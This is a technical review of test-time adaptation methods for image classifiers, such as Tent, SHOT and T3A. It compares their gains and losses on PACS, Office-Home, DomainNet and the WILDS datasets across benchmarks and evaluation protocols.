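# Test-time adaptation on PACS, Office-Home, DomainNet and WILDS

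## What is test-time adaptation, and what do these datasets test?

Test-time adaptation refers to machine-learning techniques that change a trained model, or its outputs, after deployment, using only the unlabeled inputs it then receives. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. A classifier learns from labeled examples, and its accuracy usually falls when later pictures differ from those examples, such as when they come from another camera, show tissue stained at another hospital, or are drawings rather than photographs. Researchers call such a change a distribution shift. A domain is a group of data with a common origin, such as one drawing style, camera, hospital, or region and year.

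Adaptation gives large gains when the shift is artificial noise or blur. Results range from large gains to losses on drawings, satellite images, microscope slides and wildlife photographs. The methods' assumptions about the incoming images explain much of this difference.

### The setting

Test-time adaptation starts with a source model, a network $f_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$ trained on labeled data before deployment. The source model is usually trained with standard empirical risk minimization (ERM), which minimizes the average loss on the labeled examples and does nothing further to handle new domains. Unlabeled test images then arrive in a stream, usually in batches. The adaptation method can use the model and these images, but not the training data.

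There are practical reasons for that restriction. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) points out that bandwidth, privacy or profit may keep an owner from distributing the training data with the model, and that a deployed system may lack the computing power to process the data again. Size alone can be reason enough not to distribute the data. In an example from *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (Liang, Hu and Feng, 2020), the compressed training set takes up 7,885 megabytes and the model 173.

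Domain adaptation, an older approach to the same problem, trains a model with a loss that uses both labeled data from the source domain and unlabeled data from the target domain, so the developer must know the target before training ends. Test-time training is closer to test-time adaptation, but it also changes the training stage. The network learns an extra task that needs no labels, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated, and continues training on that task with the test images. Test-time adaptation in the strict sense leaves the training stage unchanged. Source-free domain adaptation also adapts a model without the training data, but Iwasawa and Matsuo (2021) noted in *Test-Time Classifier Adjustment Module for Model-Agnostic Domain Generalization* that it usually makes many passes over a complete set of target images before it predicts anything. This is a problem for deployed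 classifiers, which often have to make predictions immediately.

The terminology has since broadened. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats test-time adaptation as the part of "test-time learning" that deals mainly with robustness to distribution shift, alongside uses such as personalization and memory. The technical difficulty is the same as in 2020. A method cannot measure its own errors without labels, so it needs another quantity that tends to correlate with them.

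### Four methods and their assumptions

**Normalization adaptation** uses the mean and variance of the network's internal signals. Many image networks contain batch-normalization layers. Such a layer takes each channel of the network's intermediate output (one feature map, which may respond to a certain texture or edge) and rescales its values $x$:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad x' = \gamma\hat{x}+\beta$$

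Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the channel's mean and variance, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a scale and a shift that the network learned. During training, the layer computes $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from each batch and keeps a running average of both. After training, it uses the stored averages for every input. If the test images are foggy, for example, the channel's values may have a different mean and spread. The stored averages then no longer normalize them correctly, and all later layers receive inputs unlike those they were trained on.

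The remedy is to compute the two statistics from the test batch. For $n$ images whose feature maps have height $H$ and width $W$,

$$\mu_t = \frac{1}{nHW}\sum_{i,h,w} x_{ihw}, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = \frac{1}{nHW}\sum_{i,h,w}(x_{ihw}-\mu_t)^2$$

Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, described this as a change of one line of code. No parameter learns anything. Small batches give unreliable estimates, however, and for them Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, blended the stored source statistics with the new ones:

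$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{N}{N+n}\mu_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\mu_t$$

with the same weights for the variance. The setting $N$ acts like a number of imaginary training images. With $N=16$ and a batch of eight, the stored statistics carry two thirds of the weight; $N=0$ ignores them, and a very large $N$ gives back the source model. In the 2020 experiments on corrupted photographs, a ResNet-50 (a standard 50-layer network) without blending needed about eight images to beat the source model, and the gain leveled off between 16 and 32. With $N=16$ even a single image helped.

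For these results, Schneider and colleagues assumed covariate shift, in which the images change but the relation between an image and its label stays the same. They also assumed that the shift changes only the means and variances of the features. Nado and colleagues assumed that all test images are independent draws from one target distribution, so the batch has to be a fair sample of a single domain. A batch mean also depends on which classes the images show, so a change in class frequencies can make the new statistics worse than the old ones.

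**Tent**, the standard method of entropy minimization, adds learning to the recomputed statistics. Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is. If the model gives image $i$ the probability $p_{ic}$ of belonging to class $c$, then Tent's loss for a batch of $n$ images is the mean entropy, as *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023) also describes it:

$$L_{\text{ent}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{c} p_{ic}\log p_{ic}$$

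An even split between two classes has an entropy of 0.69, and a split of 90 to 10 has 0.33. Tent discards the stored means and variances. For each batch, it computes new ones layer by layer during the forward pass and makes its predictions. It then takes the gradient of the loss with respect to $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in every normalization layer and moves these parameters a small step toward lower entropy, with a learning rate that the user sets. Because this step comes after the predictions, it affects them only from the next batch on. All other parameters stay fixed. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the model, so updating only them takes little compute and limits how far the network can drift from its training.

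The rationale for this loss is that Wang and colleagues found confident predictions were more often right on corrupted images. Niu and colleagues state that this helps only if the source model's confidence is still roughly trustworthy on the new data. Otherwise, training for confidence reinforces confident mistakes. The loss also has a degenerate solution, because a single prediction reaches zero entropy once all its probability goes to the leading class, whether or not that class is correct. Tent counters this by optimizing parameters that the whole batch shares, but Iwasawa and Matsuo warned that the model may still drift toward predicting one class for everything.

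**Pseudo-labeling** treats the model's own predictions as if they were true labels. In its simplest form the method keeps predictions above a confidence threshold and trains on them. SHOT, the method of Liang and colleagues, is more elaborate. It splits the network into a feature extractor $g$ and a final classifier $h$, freezes $h$, and retrains $g$ so that the features of the target images fit the old classifier. Its loss has three terms:

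$$L(g) = L_{\text{ent}} + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar{p}_k\log\bar{p}_k - \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_{i\hat{y}_i}$$

The entropy term is the same as Tent's. In the middle term, $\bar{p}_k$ is the average probability that the model gives to class $k$ over all target images. This sum is smallest when $\bar{p}_k$ is equal for all $K$ classes, so it blocks the collapse into one class. It also pulls the predictions toward balanced classes even when the real classes are not balanced. The last term is the ordinary training loss, weighted by $\lambda$, with pseudo-labels $\hat{y}_i$ in place of true labels.

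Liang and colleagues did not take the pseudo-labels straight from the classifier. If an image belongs to the second of five classes and the model gives it probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, training on the top prediction would cement the error. SHOT therefore computes a center for each class, the average of all target features weighted by the predicted probability of that class:

$$c_k = \frac{\sum_i p_{ik}\,g(x_i)}{\sum_i p_{ik}}$$

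The method gives each image the label of the nearest center by cosine distance, then recomputes the centers from these labels and assigns the labels once more. This works only if the target images form clusters that mostly match the classes and there are enough images to locate every center. Liang and colleagues had the whole target set available. Benchmarks of test-time adaptation often run SHOT on one batch at a time, and a batch of 64 images cannot cover 65 classes. Iwasawa and Matsuo also left out label smoothing, which softens the training labels and which the original method applies to the source model. A result reported under the name SHOT may therefore come from a procedure that differs considerably from the published one.

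**T3A**, from the same paper by Iwasawa and Matsuo, changes only the last layer and uses no gradients. The last layer of a classifier holds one weight vector $\omega_k$ per class, and the model picks the class whose vector has the largest dot product with the image's feature vector $z$. One can read $\omega_k$ as a template, or prototype, of the class. The templates come from the source domains and may fit the new domain badly, so T3A rebuilds them:

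1. For each class it opens a support set that contains only the old template, scaled to length one.
2. When an image arrives, the original classifier gives it a pseudo-label, and the scaled feature vector joins the support set of that class.
3. Each set keeps only its $M$ members with the lowest prediction entropy.
4. The average of each set, $c_k$, becomes the new template, and the final prediction is the class with the largest $z\cdot c_k$.

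The number $M$ is the only setting. The procedure works on one image at a time and on networks without batch normalization, and it adds almost no computation. It requires that the frozen features still separate the classes in the new domain and that the confident pseudo-labels are mostly right. Iwasawa and Matsuo supported the focus on the last layer with an experiment on VLCS, a collection of four photographic datasets. Retraining only the last layer on labeled target images raised accuracy from 72.5% to 82.9%, compared with 84.7% for retraining the whole network. This shows how much adapting the last layer can improve accuracy when true labels are available. T3A doesn't use labels and gains much less.

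### Why expectations were high

The early successes came from ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 kinds of artificial corruption, at five strengths each, to the validation photographs of the 1,000-class ImageNet collection. In *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, a comparison known as TTAB, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured an error of 82.4% for the source model, 72.3% with normalization adaptation and 61.9% with Tent. They chose the learning rate and the number of steps using the true test labels, a practice known as oracle selection, so the figures are optimistic. A drop of 20 points from unlabeled images alone is still large. Early results suggested that such gains might not carry over to other kinds of shift. In 2020, Nado and colleagues reported weaker results on more natural shifts, and Wang and colleagues found that Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8% when a model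 trained on handwritten digits had to read house numbers.

### The datasets

PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet show the same kinds of object in several visual styles. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (2017) introduced PACS, named for its four domains (photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch), as a harder test than earlier collections of how well models work in a domain they weren't trained on. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) lists its seven classes: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) introduced Office-Home, which covers everyday objects. A single Office-Home domain can include several styles; Art, for example, contains sketches, paintings and ornaments. DomainNet, which Peng and colleagues released in 2019, is far larger, with close to 600,000 images.

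The other four datasets belong to the WILDS benchmark. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) built the benchmark with specialists from the relevant fields, looking for shifts that occur in actual use and clearly reduce performance. They consider collections such as PACS useful for controlled study but not generally representative of the shifts that deployed models meet. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added unlabeled images to several of the datasets without changing the labeled splits or metrics.

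| Dataset | What the images show | Classes | A domain is | Domains | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Animals, objects and people in four styles | 7 | a style | 4 | Accuracy (by convention) |
| Office-Home | Everyday objects as art, clipart, product pictures and photographs | 65 | a style or type of picture | 4 | Accuracy (by convention) |
| DomainNet | Objects as clipart, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs and sketches | 345 | a style | 6 | Accuracy (by convention) |
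| iWildCam | Wildlife in front of automatic cameras | 182 | a camera | 323 | Macro F1 |
| FMoW | Buildings and land use from satellites | 62 | a year and a region | 80 (16 years × 5 regions) | Worst-region accuracy |
| Camelyon17 | Patches of lymph-node tissue, with or without tumor | 2 | a hospital | 5 | Average accuracy |
| RxRx1 | Human cells after genetic treatment, under a fluorescence microscope | 1,139 | an experimental batch | 51 | Average accuracy |

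The WILDS datasets come with fixed splits that differ in ways that matter for adaptation. Camelyon17 has 302,436 training patches from three Dutch hospitals, 34,904 validation patches from a fourth and 85,054 test patches from a fifth. Koh and colleagues chose the fifth hospital for testing because its patches looked most different from the rest. Half the patches in every split contain tumor, and differences in staining account for most of the variation between hospitals. Camelyon17 therefore comes close to meeting the assumptions of normalization adaptation, which are a single test domain, steady class frequencies and a change mainly in color.

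RxRx1 is similar in some ways. Laboratories run such experiments in batches, and small differences in temperature, humidity or reagents alter the images. The training set covers 33 batches, each with one sample of every class, and the test images come from new batches. The task is difficult because the model has to tell 1,139 treatments apart.

iWildCam departs much further from the assumptions. Its 203,029 photographs come from cameras that differ in lighting, angle, vegetation and background, and also in which animals pass by and how often. More than 200 cameras supply the training images, and other cameras supply the test images. A change in how often each class occurs is a label shift, and here it arrives together with the change in appearance.

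FMoW combines a shift over time with an imbalance between regions. Training images date from before 2013, validation images from 2013 to 2015 and test images from 2016 or later, so the model must handle new construction. All five regions (Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania) appear in both the training and test data, but in very unequal numbers. Published figures for the dataset's size are inconsistent. The overview in Koh and colleagues gives 523,846 images, while Sagawa and colleagues give 141,696 for the labeled part.

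The accuracy losses that adaptation would have to recover are substantial. In the baseline runs of Koh and colleagues, the source model for Camelyon17 reached 93.2% accuracy on held-out patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% at the test hospital. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across ten training runs that differed only in random seed, so a gain of a few points on this dataset means little unless it is measured over many runs.

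### Protocols and metrics

The style datasets have no single fixed split, and researchers use them in two ways. In leave-one-domain-out evaluation, they train on all domains but one, test on the one left out, repeat this for every domain and average the results. For PACS, that means four source models, each trained on three styles. In single-source training, the model is trained on one domain and tested on each of the others, which gives twelve pairs on PACS. A model trained only on photographs has less opportunity to learn what a sketch and a photograph of a horse have in common. Neither the accuracies nor the gains from adaptation are comparable between the two protocols.

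Studies also differ in whether the model keeps its changes between batches. Online adaptation keeps them, while episodic adaptation resets the model to its source state before each batch. Keeping the changes lets the model accumulate knowledge of the new domain, but it also lets errors accumulate. The benefit outweighed the harm on ImageNet-C, where Zhao and colleagues measured 61.9% error for online Tent and 70.3% for episodic Tent. The content of each batch matters as well. If test images from many cameras or regions arrive in random order, they form a mixed-domain stream, in which a single batch contains images from several domains and its mean and variance do not exactly describe any of them.

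Accuracy is the share of correct predictions, and frequent classes dominate it. Macro F1, the metric for iWildCam, gives every class the same weight. It is the average over classes of $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, where the precision $P$ is the share of images given a class's label that belong to that class, and the recall $R$ is the share of the class's images that the model finds. Suppose 950 of 1,000 photographs show empty ground and 50 show a leopard. A model that labels every photograph "empty" has an accuracy of 95%, but its F1 is 0.97 for empty ground and zero for leopards, so its macro F1 is 0.49. Koh and colleagues chose macro F1 because rare and endangered species are the most important to monitor. On iWildCam, their source model's accuracy fell only from 75.7% on familiar cameras to 71.6% on new ones, while its macro F1 fell from 47.0 to 31.0. The average covers only classes that occur in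 the split being evaluated. Some species have only a handful of images, so a few predictions can move the score.

The metric for FMoW is worst-region accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy across the five regions. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies 55.3% of images from the Americas correctly but only 32.8% of those from Africa, so its score is 32.8%. An adaptation method that raises this model's accuracy in the other four regions but not in Africa would not improve its score.

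## Does adaptation help on PACS and Office-Home?

In a 2023 benchmark, the best adaptation method cut a source model's error on PACS from 39.5% to 17.8%. In other studies on PACS, which trained the source model on more styles, adaptation mostly raised accuracy by one to three points and sometimes lowered it. The PACS results differ mostly because the source models were trained on different data. On Office-Home, no method in the benchmark or the other studies gained as much as four points.

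### The TTAB benchmark

Zhao and colleagues built TTAB because earlier papers had tested their methods with different networks, settings and kinds of shift, which made the results hard to compare. They ran ten methods in a common setup. For PACS and Office-Home, the source model was a ResNet-50 with a second output that predicts an image's rotation. Test-time training, one of the ten methods, needs this output. Each run used three random seeds, and the reported error is an average over the target domains. Each batch came from a single style.

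The commands that Zhao and colleagues published with their code train this network only on the art domain of each dataset. The published script is a revised version of the one they used for the paper, but the error rates are consistent with training on one style. A ResNet-50 trained on three PACS styles misclassifies about 15% of the images in the fourth, while the TTAB source model misclassifies 39.5%. TTAB therefore measures adaptation from art to photographs, cartoons and sketches on PACS, and from art to clipart, product pictures and photographs on Office-Home. The art training sets are also small. *A Step Towards Robust Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists 2,048 art images out of 9,991 in PACS and 2,427 out of 15,588 in Office-Home.

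The table gives the 2023 errors in percent, with the change from the source model in points. The settings come from oracle selection.

| Method | PACS error | Change | Office-Home error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 39.5 | | 39.2 | |
| Normalization adaptation | 27.6 | −11.9 | 39.6 | +0.4 |
| Tent, episodic | 26.1 | −13.4 | 38.4 | −0.8 |
| Tent, online | 22.7 | −16.8 | 37.6 | −1.6 |
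| SHOT, episodic | 22.0 | −17.5 | 35.9 | −3.3 |
| SHOT, online | 17.8 | −21.7 | 35.5 | −3.7 |
| T3A | 31.0 | −8.5 | 35.7 | −3.5 |
| CoTTA, episodic | 28.6 | −10.9 | 53.7 | +14.5 |
| CoTTA, online | 31.7 | −7.8 | 52.9 | +13.7 |
| MEMO, episodic | 39.4 | −0.1 | 37.6 | −1.6 |
| MEMO, online | 75.5 | +36.0 | 91.3 | +52.1 |

On PACS, normalization adaptation accounts for 11.9 of the 16.8 points that online Tent gains. PACS suits normalization adaptation well because every batch has a single style that differs strongly from art. Entropy minimization adds another 1.5 points if the model resets after each batch and 4.9 if it keeps its changes. SAR and Conjugate PL, two later methods related to Tent, reached almost the same error as Tent when run online (22.7% and 21.8%). SHOT reduced error by about five points more than Tent.

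The Office-Home source model starts from nearly the same error as the PACS model, so it has about as much room to improve. But replacing its normalization statistics with those of the test batch made it slightly worse. Tent's learning step then recovered two points, for a net gain of 1.6. T3A, the weakest of the four main methods on PACS, came within 0.2 points of SHOT on Office-Home. T3A leaves the normalization statistics unchanged, so it avoids the small loss that Tent first has to recover. One possible reason for that loss is that Office-Home's art domain already mixes several styles, so statistics stored from it may fit new styles about as well as statistics from a single test batch.

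Some methods failed badly, including MEMO, which makes many altered copies of a test image and lowers the entropy of the average prediction over them. MEMO has little effect on accuracy if it resets the model after each image. When it carried its changes forward, the error rose to 75.5% on PACS and 91.3% on Office-Home, even with the best settings that a search using true labels could find. With equally common classes, random guessing would be wrong about 86% of the time on the seven classes in PACS and 98.5% of the time on the 65 in Office-Home, so the adapted Office-Home model had lost most of its accuracy. Zhao and colleagues concluded that MEMO works only episodically, meaning with a reset after each image.

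CoTTA trains the model toward the predictions of a slowly changing average of its own past versions. It helped on PACS but raised the Office-Home error by about 14 points, whether or not the model was reset, so errors that build up from batch to batch can't be the main cause of that increase. Test-time training also raised the Office-Home error, to 40.2% when episodic and 42.2% when online.

Zhao and colleagues wrote that every method except online MEMO improved average performance across four datasets (PACS, Office-Home and two collections of small photographs). But in their results, online CoTTA's error rate averages 41.6% across the four, higher than the source model's 34.0%.

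### Results with several training styles

In 2021, Iwasawa and Matsuo tested T3A with leave-one-domain-out evaluation, training each source model on three styles. They used DomainBed, a software library for comparing training methods under domain shift. By default, DomainBed freezes a ResNet's batch-normalization layers during training on the source domains. This leaves Tent without the layers it normally updates, so Iwasawa and Matsuo wrote two substitutes.

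- **Tent-BN** inserts one new batch-normalization layer directly before the last layer. It normalizes the final features with the statistics of the test data, and learns the new layer's scale and shift by minimizing entropy. Everything before that layer stays as it was, so Tent-BN can't correct a change in color or texture at the early layers where it first has an effect.
- **Tent-C** leaves the features alone and trains the weights of the last layer to minimize entropy.

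Neither is the method that Wang and colleagues published, and a poor result for one of them says little about the original Tent.

The tuning was also stricter than in TTAB. Iwasawa and Matsuo tried six values for the size of T3A's support sets, and three learning rates with one or three steps per batch for the Tent variants. They chose the settings that did best on held-out labeled images from the training domains, which a developer could do before deployment.

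Jin, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Generalization through the Lens of Angular Invariance*, applied the same three methods to their own source model, AIDGN. It is trained on the assumption that the direction of a feature vector indicates the class and stays stable across domains, while the vector's length varies. The next table gives ResNet-50 accuracies in percent, with the gain over the unadapted model in brackets. The AIDGN rows come from Jin and colleagues and the rest from Iwasawa and Matsuo. CORAL is a training method that aligns the means and covariances of the features across the training domains.

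| Dataset and source model | Unadapted | T3A | Tent-BN | Tent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, standard training | 83.6 | 85.3 (+1.7) | 84.8 (+1.2) | 82.3 (−1.3) |
| PACS, CORAL | 84.2 | 85.6 (+1.4) | 85.6 (+1.4) | 83.7 (−0.5) |
| PACS, AIDGN | 86.6 | 86.6 (0.0) | 85.8 (−0.8) | 84.0 (−2.6) |
| Office-Home, standard training | 66.4 | 68.3 (+1.9) | 67.0 (+0.6) | 65.7 (−0.7) |
| Office-Home, CORAL | 68.3 | 69.2 (+0.9) | 69.2 (+0.9) | 68.2 (−0.1) |
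| Office-Home, AIDGN | 68.8 | 68.9 (+0.1) | 68.6 (−0.2) | 68.2 (−0.6) |

Tent-BN lowered one model's accuracy from 86.6% to 85.8%. On both datasets, T3A's gain shrinks as the source model improves, and the adapted accuracies end up close together. Jin and colleagues argue that AIDGN already separates the classes well and makes confident predictions, which leaves nothing for these methods to improve. T3A may also fail to help because its new templates depend only on the direction of the feature vectors, and AIDGN has already trained its classifier to rely on direction.

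The gain on PACS with standard training also deserves some caution because, as Iwasawa and Matsuo noted, their baseline was low. Their unadapted model scored 83.6%, compared with 85.5% in the published DomainBed results for the same training method and 85.8% when Jin and colleagues repeated it. T3A raised the weaker model to 85.3%, still below both of the other unadapted models, so a better training run would have helped as much as the adaptation. Iwasawa and Matsuo's significance test pools 48 pairs of runs from four datasets, so it supports an average gain of 1.5 points across those datasets rather than the PACS figure alone.

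T3A's gains are at least consistent. Iwasawa and Matsuo tested it with ten pretrained networks and found a gain every time on both datasets, of 0.3 to 1.7 points on PACS and 0.5 to 2.9 on Office-Home. *Test-Time Adaptation via Self-Training with Nearest Neighbor Information* (2022) reran T3A with the published code and got 80.8% on PACS and 63.2% on Office-Home, close to the original 81.4% and 63.2% for the smaller ResNet-18. *Adaptive Domain Generalization via Online Disagreement Minimization* (2022) compared T3A with Tent, SHOT and pseudo-labeling and found that only T3A improved accuracy on every dataset.

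### Why the gains on PACS differ so much

TTAB and the T3A study differ in their networks, tuning and training data. Another experiment by Iwasawa and Matsuo lets us examine these differences separately. They kept the batch-normalization layers active in a ResNet-50, so that normalization adaptation and the original Tent could run, and again trained on three styles. The table compares the accuracy gains with those from TTAB, using the online versions of Tent and SHOT.

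| | PACS, trained on art | PACS, trained on three styles | Office-Home, trained on art | Office-Home, trained on three styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of source model | 60.5 | 84.1 | 60.8 | 66.9 |
| Normalization adaptation | +11.9 | +1.7 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Tent | +16.8 | +2.9 | +1.6 | 0.0 |
| SHOT | +21.7 | +0.7 | +3.7 | +1.1 |
| T3A | +8.5 | +1.0 | +3.5 | +1.3 |

**The network** explains a little of the difference in Tent's gains. When the network has the batch normalization layers that Tent is designed to adapt, Tent gains 2.9 points on PACS, more than the substitutes Tent-BN and Tent-C. Some of the pessimism about Tent in leave-one-domain-out studies therefore comes from results for those substitutes. Network size also matters somewhat, since Tent gained 4.4 points with a ResNet-18, which started from 79.5%. But the two networks compared in the table are both ResNet-50s with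 working batch normalization, and their gains from Tent still differ by 14 points.

**Tuning** can't explain most of that difference either. The best evidence is normalization adaptation, which has no learning rate or number of steps. TTAB also ran it with $N=0$ throughout, so TTAB had nothing to tune with the true labels. Normalization adaptation still gained 11.9 points in TTAB and only 1.7 with three training styles, so about ten of the 14 points appear without any tuning.

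Iwasawa and Matsuo also chose settings again using labeled images from the target domain. Tent had been half a point behind T3A on average over four datasets, and with the new settings it roughly matched T3A. This change is small compared with the effect in question.

SHOT's numbers are the hardest in the table to interpret. Its gain falls from 21.7 points to 0.7, and tuning may matter more for SHOT, which changes most of the network. The two studies also prepared its source model differently, since the TTAB training commands turn on label smoothing and Iwasawa and Matsuo left it out.

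The remaining difference between the two studies is their **training data**, and it is large. TTAB averages over three target domains and leave-one-domain-out over four, but this hardly affects the comparison. On TTAB's three targets, the standard model of Jin and colleagues averages 85.6% on PACS and 68.8% on Office-Home without adaptation. That is 25 points higher on PACS and 8 higher on Office-Home than training on art alone. Training on more styles also means training on more images. A model tested on sketches can learn from up to 6,062 pictures in the other three PACS domains, against 2,048 in art, so these results don't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

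Training on more labeled styles looks like a better choice than test-time adaptation. The best adapted model in TTAB reaches 82.2% accuracy on PACS and 64.5% on Office-Home, with settings chosen using the true labels. The unadapted models trained on three styles are more accurate on both datasets.

Gains inevitably shrink somewhat with a stronger source model because it has fewer errors to correct, but they shrink more than this explains. On PACS, Tent removed 43% of the source model's errors when the model was trained on art, but only 18% when it was trained on three styles. At 43%, the second gain would have been almost seven points instead of 2.9. These methods must be worse at correcting the kinds of errors that remain.

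A likely explanation is that a network trained only on paintings stores the feature statistics of paintings, which fit sketches badly. A network trained on three styles has had to learn features that work across styles, so replacing its statistics changes less. Zhao and colleagues observed something similar with artificial corruptions. Models trained with AugMix and PixMix, which distort or blend the training images, were more accurate on corrupted images before adaptation, and adaptation then added little.

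The same reasoning may explain the small gains on Office-Home. Training on more styles helped only a third as much there as on PACS, which suggests that style doesn't cause most of the errors on Office-Home.

These results don't come from a controlled experiment, which would train the same network once on one style and once on three, with identical adaptation settings. The TTAB source models also learned the rotation task, while Iwasawa and Matsuo's did not. The exact contribution of each factor is uncertain, but I see no way to attribute most of the PACS difference to tuning or network design.

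### Results by target domain

The four styles differ greatly in difficulty, which an average doesn't show. The next table gives the accuracies from Jin and colleagues for each target domain, again after training on the other three.

| Target domain | Standard training, unadapted | AIDGN, unadapted | AIDGN + T3A | AIDGN + Tent-BN | AIDGN + Tent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS: photo | 97.5 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 97.4 |
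| PACS: art | 86.5 | 87.9 | 87.9 | 86.5 | 87.9 |
| PACS: cartoon | 79.9 | 82.1 | 82.1 | 81.0 | 76.7 |
| PACS: sketch | 79.3 | 78.8 | 78.7 | 78.0 | 74.1 |
| Office-Home: art | 61.2 | 64.9 | 64.9 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| Office-Home: clipart | 52.9 | 54.7 | 55.1 | 55.0 | 53.5 |
| Office-Home: product | 76.1 | 76.5 | 76.6 | 76.1 | 76.3 |
| Office-Home: photo | 77.5 | 79.1 | 79.1 | 78.8 | 78.3 |

Adaptation has almost no room to improve accuracy on the photographs in PACS, because the network was pretrained on ImageNet photographs and already classifies more than 97% of the PACS ones correctly. Nearly all the loss in accuracy from Tent-C is on cartoons (−5.4 points) and sketches (−4.7). The reported uncertainty for both is about 2.5 points over three runs, compared with 0.2 and 0.9 for the unadapted model, so the size of the loss varies considerably between runs.

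The gains are largest on the same styles. In Iwasawa and Matsuo's experiments, T3A raised the accuracy of a model with standard training by 2.5 points on sketches and 2.4 on cartoons, but by only 1.3 on art and 0.4 on photographs. But Tent-C lowered the same model's accuracy on sketches from 74.6% to 68.9%. Adaptation has the most errors to correct in the domains where the source model is weakest, but it also has to learn from the model's least reliable predictions there.

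The usual PACS average gives each style the same weight, although sketches make up 39% of the images and photographs 17%. If every image counted equally, Tent-C would lower AIDGN's average accuracy by 3.1 points instead of 2.6.

On Office-Home, clipart is by far the hardest target. T3A's only visible gain on AIDGN, 0.4 points, is on clipart, and so is Tent-C's largest loss. On the other three domains, methods mostly differ by a few tenths of a point, which is no more than the variation between runs. TTAB gives only averages over its targets, so we can't tell how much of its large PACS gain comes from sketches.

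### Work since 2025

Researchers still use both protocols. *Test-Time Distillation for Continual Model Adaptation* (2025) trains only on the art domain of PACS and Office-Home and adapts to the other three, as TTAB does. *Should Bias be Eliminated?* (2025) trains on three domains and tests on the fourth. For PACS, it also picks the final model by its performance on the held-out domain, a form of oracle selection. The two papers' gains on PACS are therefore not comparable.

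Larger pretrained models have raised accuracy before adaptation, and the gains from adaptation on PACS remain small. *COLA* (2025), which adapts the image-and-text model CLIP, improved on its PACS baseline by 2.4 points with a ResNet-101 and by 1.9 points with a vision transformer.

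## Does adaptation help on DomainNet?

Adaptation helps on only some parts of DomainNet. It has reduced errors on clipart, paintings and sketches, but it hardly changes them on quick drawings, and it made one strong model much worse on infographics. For source models trained on several DomainNet styles, the usual methods have changed average accuracy by less than three points, lowering it more often than raising it.

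### Three versions of the dataset

*Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2018) introduced DomainNet, collecting the clipart, infographic, painting, photograph and sketch images by searching the web for each category name together with the domain name. The quickdraw domain contains 500 drawings for each of the 345 categories, taken from "Quick, Draw!", an online game whose players draw a requested object. *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021) lists quickdraw and photographs as the largest domains, with about 172,500 images each, and clipart as the smallest, with 48,129.

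Researchers who use all 345 classes train their source model on DomainNet itself, usually on five domains at a time. Many adaptation studies, including *COLA*, use DomainNet-126, a smaller version with 126 classes and about 145,000 images. Accuracies on the two versions are not comparable, because DomainNet-126 leaves out infographics and quick drawings, which are by far the hardest domains. In *Improved Test-Time Adaptation for Domain Generalization* (2023), a source model with standard training classified 14.0% of infographics and 11.7% of quick drawings correctly, compared with 40% to 52% in each of the other four domains.

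The third version, ImageNet-D, can be used to test models trained on ImageNet without retraining them. Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021) matched 164 DomainNet classes with 463 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*. Most of the DomainNet classes have a single counterpart, but "dog" has 132, one for each breed, and any of them counts as correct. The model chooses among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, so it can predict a class that isn't in ImageNet-D. A ResNet-50 misclassifies 40.1% of DomainNet's photographs, and for 27.6% of all the photographs it predicts a class outside ImageNet-D. Its error on ImageNet's own photographs of the same classes is 12.1%.

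### ImageNet models on DomainNet images

Rusak and colleagues adapted a ResNet-50 to each of the six domains separately. They compared normalization adaptation, entropy minimization with one pass through the images, and a method of their own called robust pseudo-labeling, with five passes. Robust pseudo-labeling takes the model's top class as the label, as ordinary pseudo-labeling does, but replaces the usual loss $-\log p$ with

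$$\ell = \frac{1-p^{q}}{q}, \qquad q = 0.8$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the pseudo-label. The gradient of this loss is the usual gradient multiplied by $p^q$. A label with a probability of 0.9 keeps 92% of its usual influence, and one with a probability of 0.05 keeps only 9%, so doubtful labels do less damage.

Both learning methods changed only the scales and shifts of the normalization layers. Rusak and colleagues used corrupted ImageNet photographs to choose the learning rate and number of passes, so no DomainNet labels influenced the tuning.

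To average over domains of such different difficulty, they divided the error $E_d$ in each domain by the error of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, and took the mean of the six ratios:

$$\text{mDE} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{d=1}^{6}\frac{E_d}{E_d^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

The result is the mean domain error, in percent. A model that scores 100 does as badly as AlexNet. Since AlexNet misclassifies 54.9% of the photographs and 99.7% of the quick drawings, a one-point change in error on photographs affects the score almost twice as much as the same change on quick drawings.

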